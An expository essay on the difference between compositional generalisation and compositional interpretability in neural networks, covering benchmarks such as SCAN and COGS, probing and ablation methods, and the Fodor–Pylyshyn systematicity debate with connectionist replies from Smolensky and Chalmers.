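# Compositional generalisation and compositional interpretability as two distinct properties of neural networks

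## Background: combining learned rules, and looking inside a network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the program's outputs match a set of examples. A network generalises compositionally if it can cope with familiar pieces in an unfamiliar arrangement. It is compositionally interpretable if someone can understand it by examining its parts and how they combine. These properties are distinct, though the word their names share can make them seem to come together. That word comes from the study of language and is harder to define than it looks.

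### The principle of compositionality

The principle of compositionality holds that the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. Nefdt and Potts (2024), in *Compositionality*, use the example "the kitten sleeps quietly". One step combines the meanings of "the" and "kitten", another combines those of "sleeps" and "quietly", and a last step combines the two results. Someone who knows the words and the rules can understand "the puppy sleeps quietly" without having heard it before. Much of the principle's appeal is that a limited stock of words and rules can account for far more sentences than anyone could memorise.

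Taken alone, though, the principle rules out almost nothing, because it doesn't specify what the parts are. "Sleeps" could be one part or two, "sleep" plus the present tense. "A lot of" could be three words or one fixed unit. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) point out in *Compositionality decomposed* that one can even treat every whole sentence as a single part and look up its meaning in an enormous dictionary. That satisfies the principle too, although the dictionary is no help with a new sentence. Nefdt and Potts go further and say that, under the standard definition, any assignment of meanings can be recast as compositional with enough effort, though they add that this possibility is not a reason to do so.

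Calling a language, a task or a network compositional is meaningful only relative to a decomposition, which is a chosen set of parts and rules for combining them. The choice is obvious for arithmetic, but linguists disagree about it for English, and nobody knows in advance which decomposition applies inside a trained network.

### Testing on new combinations

One way around the difficulty is to invent a small language, so that the experimenter knows its parts and rules. Lake and Baroni (2017) did this in *Generalization without Systematicity* with SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands built from 13 words. The network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions. "Jump" becomes JUMP, and "jump around right" becomes a right turn and a jump, repeated four times.

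The experimenter then decides which commands to use for training and which to hold out for the test. In one SCAN split, the training data contain "jump" only by itself, but include the full range of commands for the other verbs, such as "run", "run twice" and "walk opposite left and run twice". The held-out items are the longer commands containing "jump", such as "jump twice", whose correct output is JUMP JUMP. Anyone who knows "run", "run twice" and "jump" can work out that answer.

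The best network that Lake and Baroni tried got 1.2% of these commands right. When they instead held out a random fifth of all commands, the best network got 99.8%. These results come from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one word at a time and which transformers have largely replaced. The gap is still informative because none of the test commands in either case appeared in training. Yet when "turn left", rather than "jump", was the command that training showed only in isolation, the best score was 90.3%. Lake and Baroni's explanation is that the left-turn action also occurs in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", while the JUMP action occurs only with the bare word "jump".

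The "jump" split is arguably a bit unfair, because the network has little evidence that "jump" is the same sort of word as "run". *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), a follow-up by Loula, Baroni and Lake, avoids this by using only words that already appear in combination in the training data. The network is trained on commands including "walk left", "walk right" and "jump around left", then tested on "jump around right".

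COGS, which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen published in 2020, applies the same idea to simple English sentences. The network has to turn each sentence into a logical formula that records who did what to whom. The training data might include "A hedgehog ate the cake", with "hedgehog" appearing only as a subject. The test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog", where "hedgehog" is an object. Many other nouns appear in both positions in the training data, so the network does get examples of the rule.

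Recombining known words is only one of the things people have in mind when they call behaviour compositional. Hupkes and colleagues collected five from linguistics and philosophy and made a test out of each:

- Systematicity is the recombination that SCAN and COGS ask for. Someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" should understand "brown cat".
- Productivity concerns length. After training on commands with up to eight operations, can the model handle nine or more?
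- Substitutivity concerns synonyms. Replacing "sofa" with "couch" in an instruction should leave the response as it was.
- Localism is about working out the small pieces first, whatever surrounds them. A model that does this should give the same answer for 14 − (2 + 3) as for 14 − 5.
- Overgeneralisation is a matter of how learning goes. A child who says "goed" has applied the past-tense rule to a verb that breaks it, which is decent evidence that the child has the rule. One can watch for the same mistake in a network during training.

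A model can do well on some of these tests and badly on others. On an artificial string-editing task, the transformer that Hupkes and colleagues trained scored 92% overall, 72% on systematicity and 50% on productivity. They present these scores to demonstrate the tests, not to judge transformers in general. In that task, "echo" repeats the last letter of a string and "reverse" turns the string around. In a typical failure on the localism test, a model could answer "reverse echo A B C D E" but not "reverse A B C D E E", though the correct output is the same. Applying "echo" and then "reverse" would have required the model to reverse a six-letter string, and no string in training had more than five letters. Hupkes and colleagues suspect that it had learned the pair as one operation. If so, it reached the right answer without using the two separate operations that the experimenters had defined.

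### How the training set shapes the score

In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (November 2026), Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues studied how much such scores depend on which combinations are used in training. They trained small transformers on chains of simple functions, such as sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels, or returning the most frequent letter. Some models, which they call direct, learned to give only the final answer, while others learned to write out each intermediate result as well.

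Two different chains can compute the same function. For example, if the most frequent letter in a string is a vowel, keeping the vowels and taking the most frequent letter gives the same result in either order. Pruthi and colleagues call this composition equivalence. Because of it, a test chain can be a new sequence but compute a function already covered in training.

The direct models' accuracy depended heavily on this. In one experiment, every function was a random one-to-one lookup table, so almost no two chains were equivalent. The direct models scored zero on unseen chains of every length from two to six functions, while the models that wrote out their steps stayed near-perfect. With the more varied functions and chains of six, the direct models' accuracy rose from about zero when no test chain had an equivalent in training to roughly 80% when all of them did.

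The other factor is module coverage, meaning how closely the positions and neighbours of each function in training match those in the test. For positions, Pruthi and colleagues measure the mismatch as

D_pos = (1/k) Σⱼ D_KL( P_test(Tⱼ) ‖ P_train(Tⱼ) )

Here k is the length of the chain, Tⱼ is the function in position j, and the sum runs over all k positions. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another and is zero when they match. As D_pos went up, accuracy went down, and this time writing out the steps did not prevent the drop. If a function nearly always came first in training, a model may well fail to apply it correctly in third position.

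A network can therefore score highly because it has learned certain whole functions and is tested on them under new descriptions, and it can score poorly because its training set is unbalanced. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that a test combination should count as unseen only if it computes something that no training combination computes. They found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a pretrained language model, to predict the output of computer programs. Accuracy rose substantially when the extra training data included other programs that do the same job, and only slightly on jobs with no such programs. They had less control in this experiment because real programs differ in many ways at once. The models are also small by the standards of late 2026, so the size of the effect in the largest current systems is still an open question.

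### Looking inside

Scores like these measure a network's outputs. To learn how the network produces those outputs, researchers study its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes when processing a particular input.

The easiest tool to use is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the activations. To train a probe for tense, a researcher runs many sentences through the network, records the activations, labels each sentence as past or present, and trains the probe to predict the label. In the simplest case, the prediction is g(Wh + b), where h is the list of activations, W and b are numbers learned in training, and g turns the result into probabilities. If the probe does well on sentences it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about tense.

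Ablation goes a step further and interferes with the network. The researcher removes or overwrites part of the activations and lets the rest of the computation run. The replacement may be zeros, an average, or the values from a different input, and overwriting of this kind also goes by the name of activation patching. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the effect of a set of components S on an input x as

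s(S, x) = M(normal run) − M(run with S overwritten)

where M is some measure of performance, such as how strongly the network favours the right answer. If s is large, the components mattered for that input.

Repeating this for many components and the connections between them lets a researcher trace a circuit, which is a set of components that together carry out a particular behaviour. One well-understood circuit continues repeated patterns. Given A B C A B, a small transformer predicts C using two attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in the text. The earlier head copies into each position some information about the item just before it, so the position of C carries information about B. At the second B, the later head uses that information to find C, which it passes on as the prediction.

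Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablating it to see whether the behaviour suffers, then overwriting the rest of the network to see whether the behaviour survives. Small circuits seldom pass both tests cleanly. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour. Some newer methods first replace parts of the network with a more readable approximation and trace the connections there. The resulting graph is easier to follow but may miss some of what the original network does.

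### Why reading a property is not enough

Probing takes far less work than this, but a successful probe does not establish that the network uses the information. A property may be readable simply because it was in the input and the network never removed it. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review by Yonatan Belinkov, notes that researchers often take good probe accuracy as a sign of good representations.

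Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this with a control. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so knowing the tense could not help. A probe still recovered tense from the networks' activations about 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and it did about as well on networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the tense information seems to have come from the ready-made word representations that the networks started from. When the networks started from random representations instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell to a little over 60%.

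The same gap shows up in transformers. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained very small transformers on nested brackets such as ([{}]), where predicting a closing bracket requires keeping track of the latest one still open. A probe could read the depth of nesting from the activations, but on the harder versions of the task, ablating the directions the probe had identified for depth did not reduce accuracy. Blocking just the attention link from a closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link reduced it by about one.

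Depth may still play a role in these networks, since Sharma and colleagues found in further interventions that the readable directions help determine where the attention goes. Ablations of this kind also have a general problem. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that deleting the one direction a probe relied on does not remove the information the probe read. The remedy is to fit a new probe to the altered activations before drawing any conclusion. After a more thorough erasure, which left nothing for any linear probe to find, the readable representations in the models under study did turn out to matter. So a probe by itself can make a property look more important than it is, and an incomplete ablation can hide that it matters.

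### The two properties

A network that gets every held-out SCAN command right, including "jump twice", generalises compositionally, meaning that it behaves correctly on unseen combinations of parts and rules from its training. If someone can also find one mechanism inside the network for "jump" and another for "twice", and show that joining the two yields the computation for "jump twice", then the network is compositionally interpretable too, at least for that command.

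That discovery did not follow from the test score. Nefdt and Potts describe a similar gap in the study of human language, between people who carry out the steps of a compositional analysis and people whose behaviour only looks as if they did. A network could also have the reverse gap, with readable parts that work together only in the arrangements included in training. Researchers disagree about whether either property leads to the other, and part of the disagreement is over which parts to look for.

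## The view that generalising depends on structured representations

One side in this disagreement holds that a system can recombine familiar pieces dependably only if its internal states also consist of reusable pieces. This view predates SCAN by decades. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, is its classic statement and concerns the human mind. Connectionists were then proposing neural networks as models of thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn defended the older picture, which they call Classical and which treats thinking as a series of operations on structured symbols, much like those in a conventional computer. They allowed that the brain might well be a network underneath, just as a program needs hardware to run on, but argued that a network without structured symbols could not explain how people think.

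### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn base their argument on a fact about people that nobody would dispute: no English speaker knows how to say that John loves the girl but not how to say that the girl loves John. They also believe that people can in principle understand endlessly many sentences, but they don't rely on this stronger claim because connectionists didn't accept it.

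Fodor and Pylyshyn use "systematicity" to mean that certain abilities always come together in a competent speaker. Someone who can say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat can also say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. If language worked like a phrase book, in which any line can be learned without the others, a speaker might know how to say the first sentence and have no idea how to say the second. Hupkes and colleagues use the same word for a test on new combinations.

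Grammar explains why people who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John". A noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase can make a sentence. Since "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases and "loves" is a transitive verb, this rule produces both of those sentences, as well as "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl". Anyone who knows the rule and the words can understand all four. If each sentence were instead an indivisible whole, understanding one would help with another about as little as understanding "rabbit" helps with "tree".

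The same argument applies to thought. People who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Both sides in the debate agreed that having a thought involves being in an internal state that represents something, so a theory has to explain why anyone who can be in one of these two states can also be in the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn again explain this by saying that the two states have the same parts in a different arrangement. The parts must also mean roughly the same thing wherever they occur. Knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean doesn't help someone understand the idiom "kicked the bucket", and the idiom isn't systematic either.

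A structured representation also needs the right parts. Suppose a network represents John's love for the girl by switching on three features, "John-agent", "loves" and "the-girl-patient". A researcher who found these features could easily read off who loves whom. But "John-agent" is no more closely related to "John-patient" than to "has-a-handle", so a network could have the first and lack the second. Fodor and Pylyshyn use this example against a proposal by the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton. It is also an early example of features that a person could read easily but that would be no use for recombination.

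Finally, the parts have to do some work. Someone who can infer P from "P and Q and R" can also infer P from "P and Q", presumably because one operation detaches P in both cases. Aydede, in *Language of Thought* (1997), reduces the whole requirement to two conditions:

- The system builds complex representations out of simple ones, and the content of the complex ones depends on the content of the simple ones and their arrangement.
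- The operations on these representations are sensitive to that arrangement.

This argument is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how good the rival explanations are. Fodor and Pylyshyn remark in parentheses that there don't seem to be any rivals, but connectionists soon proposed several.

### Law or accident

The best known of these proposals came from Paul Smolensky, who encoded the structure of a sentence across a whole pattern of network activity. Fodor and McLaughlin (1991) responded with a dilemma for connectionists in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, first published in 1990. If connectionist networks can't account for systematicity, they fail as a theory of the mind. If they account for it only through processes that respond to the parts of representations, they implement a Classical system and offer no alternative to it. McLaughlin repeated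 the dilemma in 2009, in *Systematicity redux*.

A single network that can represent both "a loves b" and "b loves a" would not satisfy Fodor and McLaughlin. In a passage quoted in Robert Hadley's *Connectionism, Systematicity, and Nomic Necessity* (1996), they grant that Smolensky could wire a network to represent "a loves b" exactly when it can represent "b loves a". But he could equally well wire one in which the ability to represent "a loves b" comes with the ability to represent *The Last of the Mohicans*. Nothing about networks as such favours the first wiring. In people, they say, the link between the first two abilities is a law of nature, so a good theory should make it unavoidable. They think the Classical theory does so, because a system that represents "a loves b" must already have a, b and "loves" as parts.

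Hadley, a computer scientist, replies that a system can have the parts without being able to rearrange them. A Classical system also needs algorithms that combine the parts in the right ways, and its defenders assume it has them. If they may assume that, connectionists may assume suitable wiring. He also doubts the law itself, since there is substantial evidence that children are only partly systematic when they first start learning a language.

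Hadley's reply seems right about necessity, but it doesn't answer a weaker version of the demand. Brakel and Frank (2009), in *Strong systematicity in sentence processing by simple recurrent networks*, ask that systematic behaviour appear robustly, without a specially designed network or a carefully arranged training set, rather than as a matter of law. That seems a fair requirement for any network that people mean to rely on. The transformers of Pruthi and colleagues would have trouble meeting it, since their accuracy fell when functions moved to unfamiliar positions in the chain.

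### Hadley's three levels

Fodor and Pylyshyn don't say what a person must already have heard to understand a new sentence. This hardly matters for adult speakers, but it matters a great deal for a network, because a test sentence can differ slightly or greatly from the training sentences. Hadley (1992), in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, therefore grades systematicity by how new the test sentences are. The scale is best known from a longer 1994 paper. In the table, the weak and strong examples come from Brakel and Frank, and the quasi-systematic test sentence comes from Hadley.

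| Level | Training sentences | Test sentence | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Dogs follow men. Women follow dogs. | Women follow men. | Only the combination. "Women" has already been a subject, and "men" an object. |
| Quasi- | Jane saw Tom. Mary saw Jane. Bob knows that Jane saw Mary. | Bob knows that Mary saw Tom. | The combination inside the embedded clause. Each word there has already had the same role in a simple sentence. |
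| Strong | Dogs follow men. Women follow dogs. | Men follow women. | The positions. "Men" has never been a subject, nor "women" an object. |

A system can be strongly systematic under the 1992 version without ever encountering an embedded clause. The 1994 version also requires it to handle words in new positions inside such clauses.

Hadley argues that people reach the strong level early. In his example, a mother at the zoo points and tells her daughter Susie, "this is an otter". Susie may soon say that this otter is chasing the other one, although she has never heard "otter" as the subject of a sentence.

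The scale also gives a way to check other people's claims. St. John and McClelland built one of the networks that seemed to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn. It learned to assign meanings to sentences made from 10 nouns and 10 verbs. It was trained on 1,750 of the 2,000 possible sentences and got 97% of the remaining 250 right. Any given noun fills any given position in a tenth of the possible sentences, which is 200. The noun would be missing from that position in training only if all 200 were among the 250 test sentences. That is extremely unlikely if St. John and McClelland chose the test set at random, as Hadley thinks they did. The training sentences almost certainly included every word in every position, so the 97% score is evidence only of weak systematicity.

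### What behaviour can reveal about the inside

Hadley's levels describe behaviour, while Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion is about internal representations. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, argue that machine learning researchers have often conflated the two, citing Fodor and Pylyshyn in papers that only measure outputs. They use "behavioural systematicity" for the correct handling of recombined parts and "representational systematicity" for internal states made of reusable constituents.

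They compare this to the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker manages to do on a given occasion. Fodor and Pylyshyn rely on the same distinction. Someone who gets lost in a complicated sentence often does better with more time or a pencil and paper, and Fodor and Pylyshyn take this to mean that the knowledge was there all along.

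Psychologists have had trouble inferring what animals and children understand from their success or failure at a task. In one task, an animal sees two red shapes and must then choose a pair of blue shapes over a pair with one red and one blue. Success was supposed to show that the animal grasps "same" and "different", but later experiments found that some animals were only responding to how mixed each set of items was. A small child who doesn't look for a hidden toy, on the other hand, may know that it still exists and just be distracted or bored.

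What one can infer about a network, then, depends on the test as well as the score. Vegner and colleagues distinguish three cases.

If a network could pass a test without being systematic, neither success nor failure on that test is evidence about whether it has structured representations. One transformer in their survey learned from records of Manhattan taxi journeys and became excellent at predicting the next turn. When the experimenters forced it off its chosen route, the share of valid journeys dropped dramatically, and they found it had learned road connections that don't exist. Next-turn accuracy was evidently a poor test of whether it had learned the map.

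If a network does well on a sound test of compositional generalisation, Fodor and Pylyshyn would say that it must have structured representations, and anyone persuaded by their argument can treat the score as evidence of them. Proof would still require looking inside the network. If researchers established that it had no such representations, the network would meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, which Vegner and colleagues say would be a significant theoretical breakthrough.

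When a network does badly on a sound test, it may lack structured representations, or it may have them and be unable to use them. The second possibility becomes more likely as systems grow more complicated, because one component can encode the parts correctly and a later one can corrupt the result before it reaches the output. Vegner and colleagues describe a transformer that encoded the relevant variables in readable form but didn't use them on new combinations.

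In this form, the view is hard to refute from behaviour alone, because success on a sound test supports it and failure is compatible with it. Only a network that passes without having reusable constituents inside would count against it, and their absence is hard to establish when nobody knows what form they would take. The view may still be right, but the test scores in its favour are weaker evidence than they look.

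### Which levels the benchmarks test

Vegner and colleagues then apply Hadley's levels to the tests that researchers use, and find that many are easier than they seem. They suspect that SCAN's random split tests only weak systematicity. Even when the training set includes just 2% of the commands, each command without a conjunction appears in it about eight times on average, so the network has probably seen every such command in every position. Another SCAN split, which holds out the commands with the longest outputs, requires at least quasi-systematicity. The split in which "jump" appears only by itself in training is meant to test strong systematicity, though without embedding. The systematicity test that Hupkes and colleagues built from string-editing operations seems to test weak systematicity, since most operations probably appear in training in most of the positions they occupy in the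 test.

So the "jump" split looks like the one that matters. But Vegner and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Jasmijn Bastings and colleagues, which argued that simple modelling tricks are enough for good performance on SCAN, without structured representations or systematicity. Lake and Baroni also found the "jump" split much harder than the "turn left" split, whose action occurred in the answers to other training commands. Hadley's levels can't explain this difference because they depend only on where words occur in the input.

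COGS is more demanding. Besides moving nouns between subject and object, it asks the network to:

- handle a familiar verb in a new construction, for example "Lina was blessed" after "Charlie blessed Emma"
- work out a noun's role from the type of verb, as with "The cobra froze" after "The cobra helped the dog"
- cope with deeper nesting than it met in training
- attach a phrase to the subject after seeing such phrases only on objects, as with "The cake on the table burned" after "Noah ate the cake on the plate"

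According to Vegner and colleagues, all of these require strong systematicity, which would make COGS a good test of it. However, COGS scores also depend on how the answers are written.

In ReCOGS, a 2023 revision of COGS, Wu and colleagues removed irrelevant symbols from the logical formulas that the network has to produce, separated the effect of longer sentences from that of deeper nesting, and weakened an accidental link between a word's position in the sentence and the numbering of variables in the formula. These changes didn't alter what any formula means, but the models from the original COGS paper did much better on the items with new sentence structures. At least part of their earlier failure was therefore due to the notation, so a low COGS score can't establish that a network lacks systematic representations. Vegner and colleagues think a high score is equally inconclusive. They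 have more confidence in SLOG, a later extension that adopts the ReCOGS changes and adds 17 new kinds of generalisation.

Hadley's levels are also hard to apply to large pretrained models. The levels depend on what was in the training data, and researchers usually can't tell whether a given word ever occurred in a given position in that data. Vegner and colleagues conclude that claims of strong systematicity may have to be limited to models that researchers train themselves.

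### Structure that people may be unable to read

If a network passes a test with none of these faults, and Fodor and Pylyshyn are right about what that implies, then the network contains reusable constituents. People may still be unable to find them, or to understand them if they find them.

The constituents of a structured representation need not be words or familiar concepts. Smolensky had suggested that networks represent each concept by many smaller features. Fodor and Pylyshyn answer in a footnote that Classical theorists had long used such features too, and that whether they exist has no bearing on which architecture is right. The view therefore allows parts much finer than "John" and "loves", and these parts may have no names in any human language.

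The other reason concerns where the parts are. Fodor and McLaughlin stipulate that something is a Classical constituent of a complex representation only if it is present whenever the complex representation is. For example, the written sentence "John loves the girl" contains the word "John". Some connectionists accepted this stipulation and concluded that their networks, whose complex representations don't contain their parts in this way, were a real alternative to the Classical view.

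Aydede thinks that both sides have made too much of whether the constituents are literally there. In his view, a system has a language of thought if it has structured representations and operations sensitive to their structure, however it meets those two conditions. He treats the literal presence of constituents as a question about implementation, like how a Pascal program is turned into machine code. Aydede leaves open whether a network could meet the second condition without literal constituents. If it could, the network would have all the structure that the argument requires, but a researcher who searched its activations for a separate piece that stands for "John" would not find one.

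## The view that generalising needs no separable parts inside

Connectionists were soon building networks of roughly this kind. The view behind them is that a network can recombine familiar pieces correctly without containing those pieces as separate items. It needs only internal states that differ in the right ways when the pieces or their arrangement differ, and later steps that respond to those differences.

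### Parts that are present and parts that can be recovered

In 1990 the philosopher Tim van Gelder distinguished two ways in which a complex representation can have parts. In concatenative compositionality, the parts are literally present in the whole, as words are in a written sentence. Functional compositionality requires only general procedures for building the whole from its parts and recovering the parts from the whole. For example, a zipped letter looks like gibberish in a text editor, but the right program recovers every word.

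Van Gelder thought that the Classical picture requires concatenative compositionality, while many connectionist models had only functional compositionality. If he was right, a network could have compositional representations without implementing a language of thought.

The philosopher David Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, explains why Fodor and Pylyshyn missed this possibility. They reasoned mainly from networks in which each concept has its own unit. Such a network switches on the same three units, for "John", "loves" and "the girl", whether John loves the girl or the girl loves John, so it can't tell the two thoughts apart. Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed that spreading each concept over many units would make no relevant difference. Chalmers thinks the difference is crucial, because the pattern for John can then change depending on whether he loves or is loved.

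Chalmers also objects on purely logical grounds. Everyone agrees that a network can implement a conventional computer and so handle compositional structure. But Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about networks makes no exception for this case, so it rules out networks that can exist and must contain a mistake. This objection seems right about their discussion of networks, but it does less to undermine their more general claim that any system, whatever its machinery, needs Classical parts to be systematic. Chalmers calls that claim question-begging, but a working system without such parts would be a better answer.

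### Tensor products

In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) worked out in detail how a network could represent structure this way. He describes a structure by its roles and what fills them. In "John loves the girl", John fills the role of lover and the girl fills the role of loved. The verb would fill a third role, but two are enough to show the method.

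Every filler and every role has its own vector, which is a list of numbers. To bind a filler f to a role r, the network multiplies each number in f by each number in r. The result is their tensor product, f ⊗ r. The representation of the whole structure is the sum of its bindings:

structure = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Suppose John is represented by the vector (1, 2), the girl by (3, 1), the role of lover by (1, 1) and the role of loved by (1, −1). Each binding of a person to a role then consists of four products, one per unit.

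| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| The girl as loved | 3 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum: John loves the girl | 4 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| Sum: the girl loves John | 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

No unit stands for John here. All four units help to represent both people, and the pattern (4, −2, 3, 1) doesn't resemble either person's vector. The two sentences still get different patterns, which they wouldn't if the network ignored the roles and just added (1, 2) to (3, 1).

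The average of units 1 and 2 and the average of units 3 and 4 together identify the lover. For "John loves the girl" they are (1, 2), which is John. Half the difference within each pair identifies the one who is loved, here (3, 1), the girl. The same method gives the right answers for the other sentence. It doesn't depend on who the fillers are, so it would work just as well for someone the network had never represented as a lover, which is the kind of novelty required for Hadley's strong level.

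Smolensky proves that this recovery is exact if each role has only one filler and the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Independence is expensive, because n independent roles need vectors at least n numbers long. With more roles than that, the fillers start to leak into one another, but they do so gradually. If the role vectors are random, of equal length and made up of N numbers, the expected leak from one role into another is about

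√( 2 / (π(N − 1)) )

The number of bindings the network can hold before the total leakage equals the correct answer therefore grows with the square root of N. For N = 101 it is about 13, though Smolensky considers this estimate very conservative.

A researcher who knows the role vectors can read off the whole structure of such a network, but would find only mixtures by inspecting the units one at a time. A network can therefore be functionally compositional and still be understandable, although people would have to find the right procedure before they could see any parts.

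### Working on the whole sentence at once

Fodor and McLaughlin argued that a network can't use structure that it stores in this form, because processes can respond only to constituents that are explicitly present. If the network has to unpack a sentence before doing anything with it, it looks like a Classical system with an unusual method of storage. Chalmers accepts that last point, and ran an experiment, first published in 1990, to test whether a network could use a sentence without unpacking it.

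The task was to turn active sentences such as "John loves Michael" into passive ones such as "Michael is loved by John". There were five choices each for the subject, verb and object, giving 125 sentences of each type. Chalmers used two networks. One, the encoder, was a recursive auto-associative memory, a design by Jordan Pollack that learns to compress three items into a pattern the size of one and then restore them. Each word was a pattern over 13 units, so the encoder had 39 input units, 13 middle units and 39 output units. Passive sentences contain phrases, so the encoder compressed each phrase first and then used the result as one item of the sentence. After training, it could encode all 250 sentences as 13 numbers each and decode them.

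The other network had 13 input, 13 hidden and 13 output units. It learned to turn the code for an active sentence directly into the code for its passive version. Chalmers trained it on 75 randomly chosen pairs and then gave it the codes for the other 50 active sentences. All 50 outputs decoded to the correct passive sentence, and a network for the reverse task also made no mistakes. Chalmers argues that a network that had memorised the 75 pairs separately would have done no better than chance on the rest.

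The result directly challenges Fodor and McLaughlin, but the challenge is fairly small because the encoder had already learned every sentence in the test, so only the transformation was new. When the encoder learned from just a sample of the sentences, it generalised much less well. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation*, a follow-up study, attributes this to the codes Chalmers chose for the words, and reports 100% generalisation with different codes.

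The test is also easy by Hadley's standards. As with St. John and McClelland's network, the randomly chosen training sentences almost certainly included every word in every position, so the perfect score is evidence only of weak systematicity. Chalmers concedes that people don't need to hear more than half of all possible sentences to learn the passive, and presents the network as evidence of what is possible, not as a model of learning. Phillips (1994), in *Connectionism and Systematicity*, argues that feedforward and recurrent networks, as researchers were using them, could not show strong systematicity, and that the distinction between concatenative and functional compositionality was not the critical issue.

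A perfect test score also doesn't rule out that the transformation network extracts the words in its hidden layer. Chalmers takes it that no extraction occurs, since the network goes straight from one sentence code to another. The 13 hidden units couldn't hold three words in their original form, which would take 39 units, but they have plenty of room to encode three choices out of five more compactly, with a separate group of units for each word.

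### Implementation and necessity

Defenders of the Classical view could say that any network that handles structure properly must be implementing symbols at some level. That claim can be tested only if a network could be systematic without implementing symbols. Fodor and McLaughlin's own definition allows for this, since it requires each constituent to be present whenever the whole representation is. Tensor products don't meet this requirement, and neither do Chalmers's sentence codes, at least until someone finds a hidden set of constituents in them.

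Smolensky thinks symbolic descriptions of what a network processes are often useful and that researchers should take them seriously. But he expects the processing itself to consist of many soft constraints acting on the whole pattern at once. In his view, a network that merely implemented a symbolic program might be faster and tolerate faults better than the program, but it would be just as brittle.

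Chalmers adds that a network could implement symbols for compositional tasks without vindicating the Classical theory of mind, because perception, motor control, memory and much else seem to depend little on compositionality. By analogy, he imagines two behaviourists who complain that any theory able to explain conditioning merely implements behaviourism. This is a good defence of connectionism as a theory of mind, but it doesn't address whether the compositional tasks themselves require separate parts.

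Fodor and McLaughlin also demand that systematicity be unavoidable, not just possible. Chalmers replies that they are considering the wrong alternative, a network with different wiring. Such a network might well not be systematic, but the same is true of a brain with different wiring. He argues that the relevant test is whether the system would still have become systematic if it had developed in a different environment. A complete explanation would identify a property that makes networks systematic and show how ordinary development reliably produces it. Chalmers admits that connectionists had no such account of development in 1993.

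Philosophers didn't settle the debate. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally unclear whether the available models met the challenge. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* defends Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument against Smolensky, Chalmers and other critics, but holds that the argument fails for a reason other than the ones they give.

### Fluent networks without clear rules

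By the late 2010s, commercial translation services were using neural networks, and few people still doubted that these networks could handle language on a large scale. Baroni (2019) argues in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* that they did so without learning systematic rules of composition.

Some of his evidence concerns grammar. Kristina Gulordava and colleagues trained a recurrent network to predict the next word in Wikipedia text, then tested it on nonsense sentences, so that it couldn't use meaning to choose the verb. In one of these, "the wars on which I should revise your hunt" takes "understand", not "understands". In Italian, the network preferred the grammatical version 85.5% of the time, compared with 88.4% for people and 50% for guessing. Of the four languages in the study, it did worst in English, at 74%.

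The rest of the evidence comes mostly from SCAN. Recurrent networks tuned more carefully than the original ones still scored only 12.5% on the "jump" split and 2.5% on "around right", despite a perfect score on the random split. A convolutional network, which processes a sequence without recurrence, reached 69.2% and 56.7%. Roberto Dessì and Baroni found its mistakes spread fairly evenly across the different kinds of command, which suggests that it had not simply learned some rules, such as the one for "twice", and missed others, such as the one for "thrice". For example, it could carry out "run around right" but not "walk around right", and "jump left after walk" but not "jump left after run".

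Baroni concludes that a network can be productive without being compositional. In one experiment Baroni mentions, networks invented their own codes, and some of the less compositional codes generalised as well as the more compositional ones.

This is good evidence that a lot of useful generalisation doesn't depend on rules, but weaker evidence for what Chalmers wanted to show. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of mastery, and a network that can run around right but can't walk around right hasn't mastered "around right". The grammar results are also a problem for the view, because Gulordava's network seems to have had some fairly separable parts for a task it did well. Yair Lakretz and colleagues later found that a very small number of its units carried information about whether a distant noun was singular or plural. When they set these units to zero, the network's performance on agreement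 fell towards chance. The same units had strong connections to others that were sensitive to the structure of the sentence.

### Training a network to compose

The view still lacked an example of an ordinary network that reliably recombined words. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, produced one by changing how they trained it.

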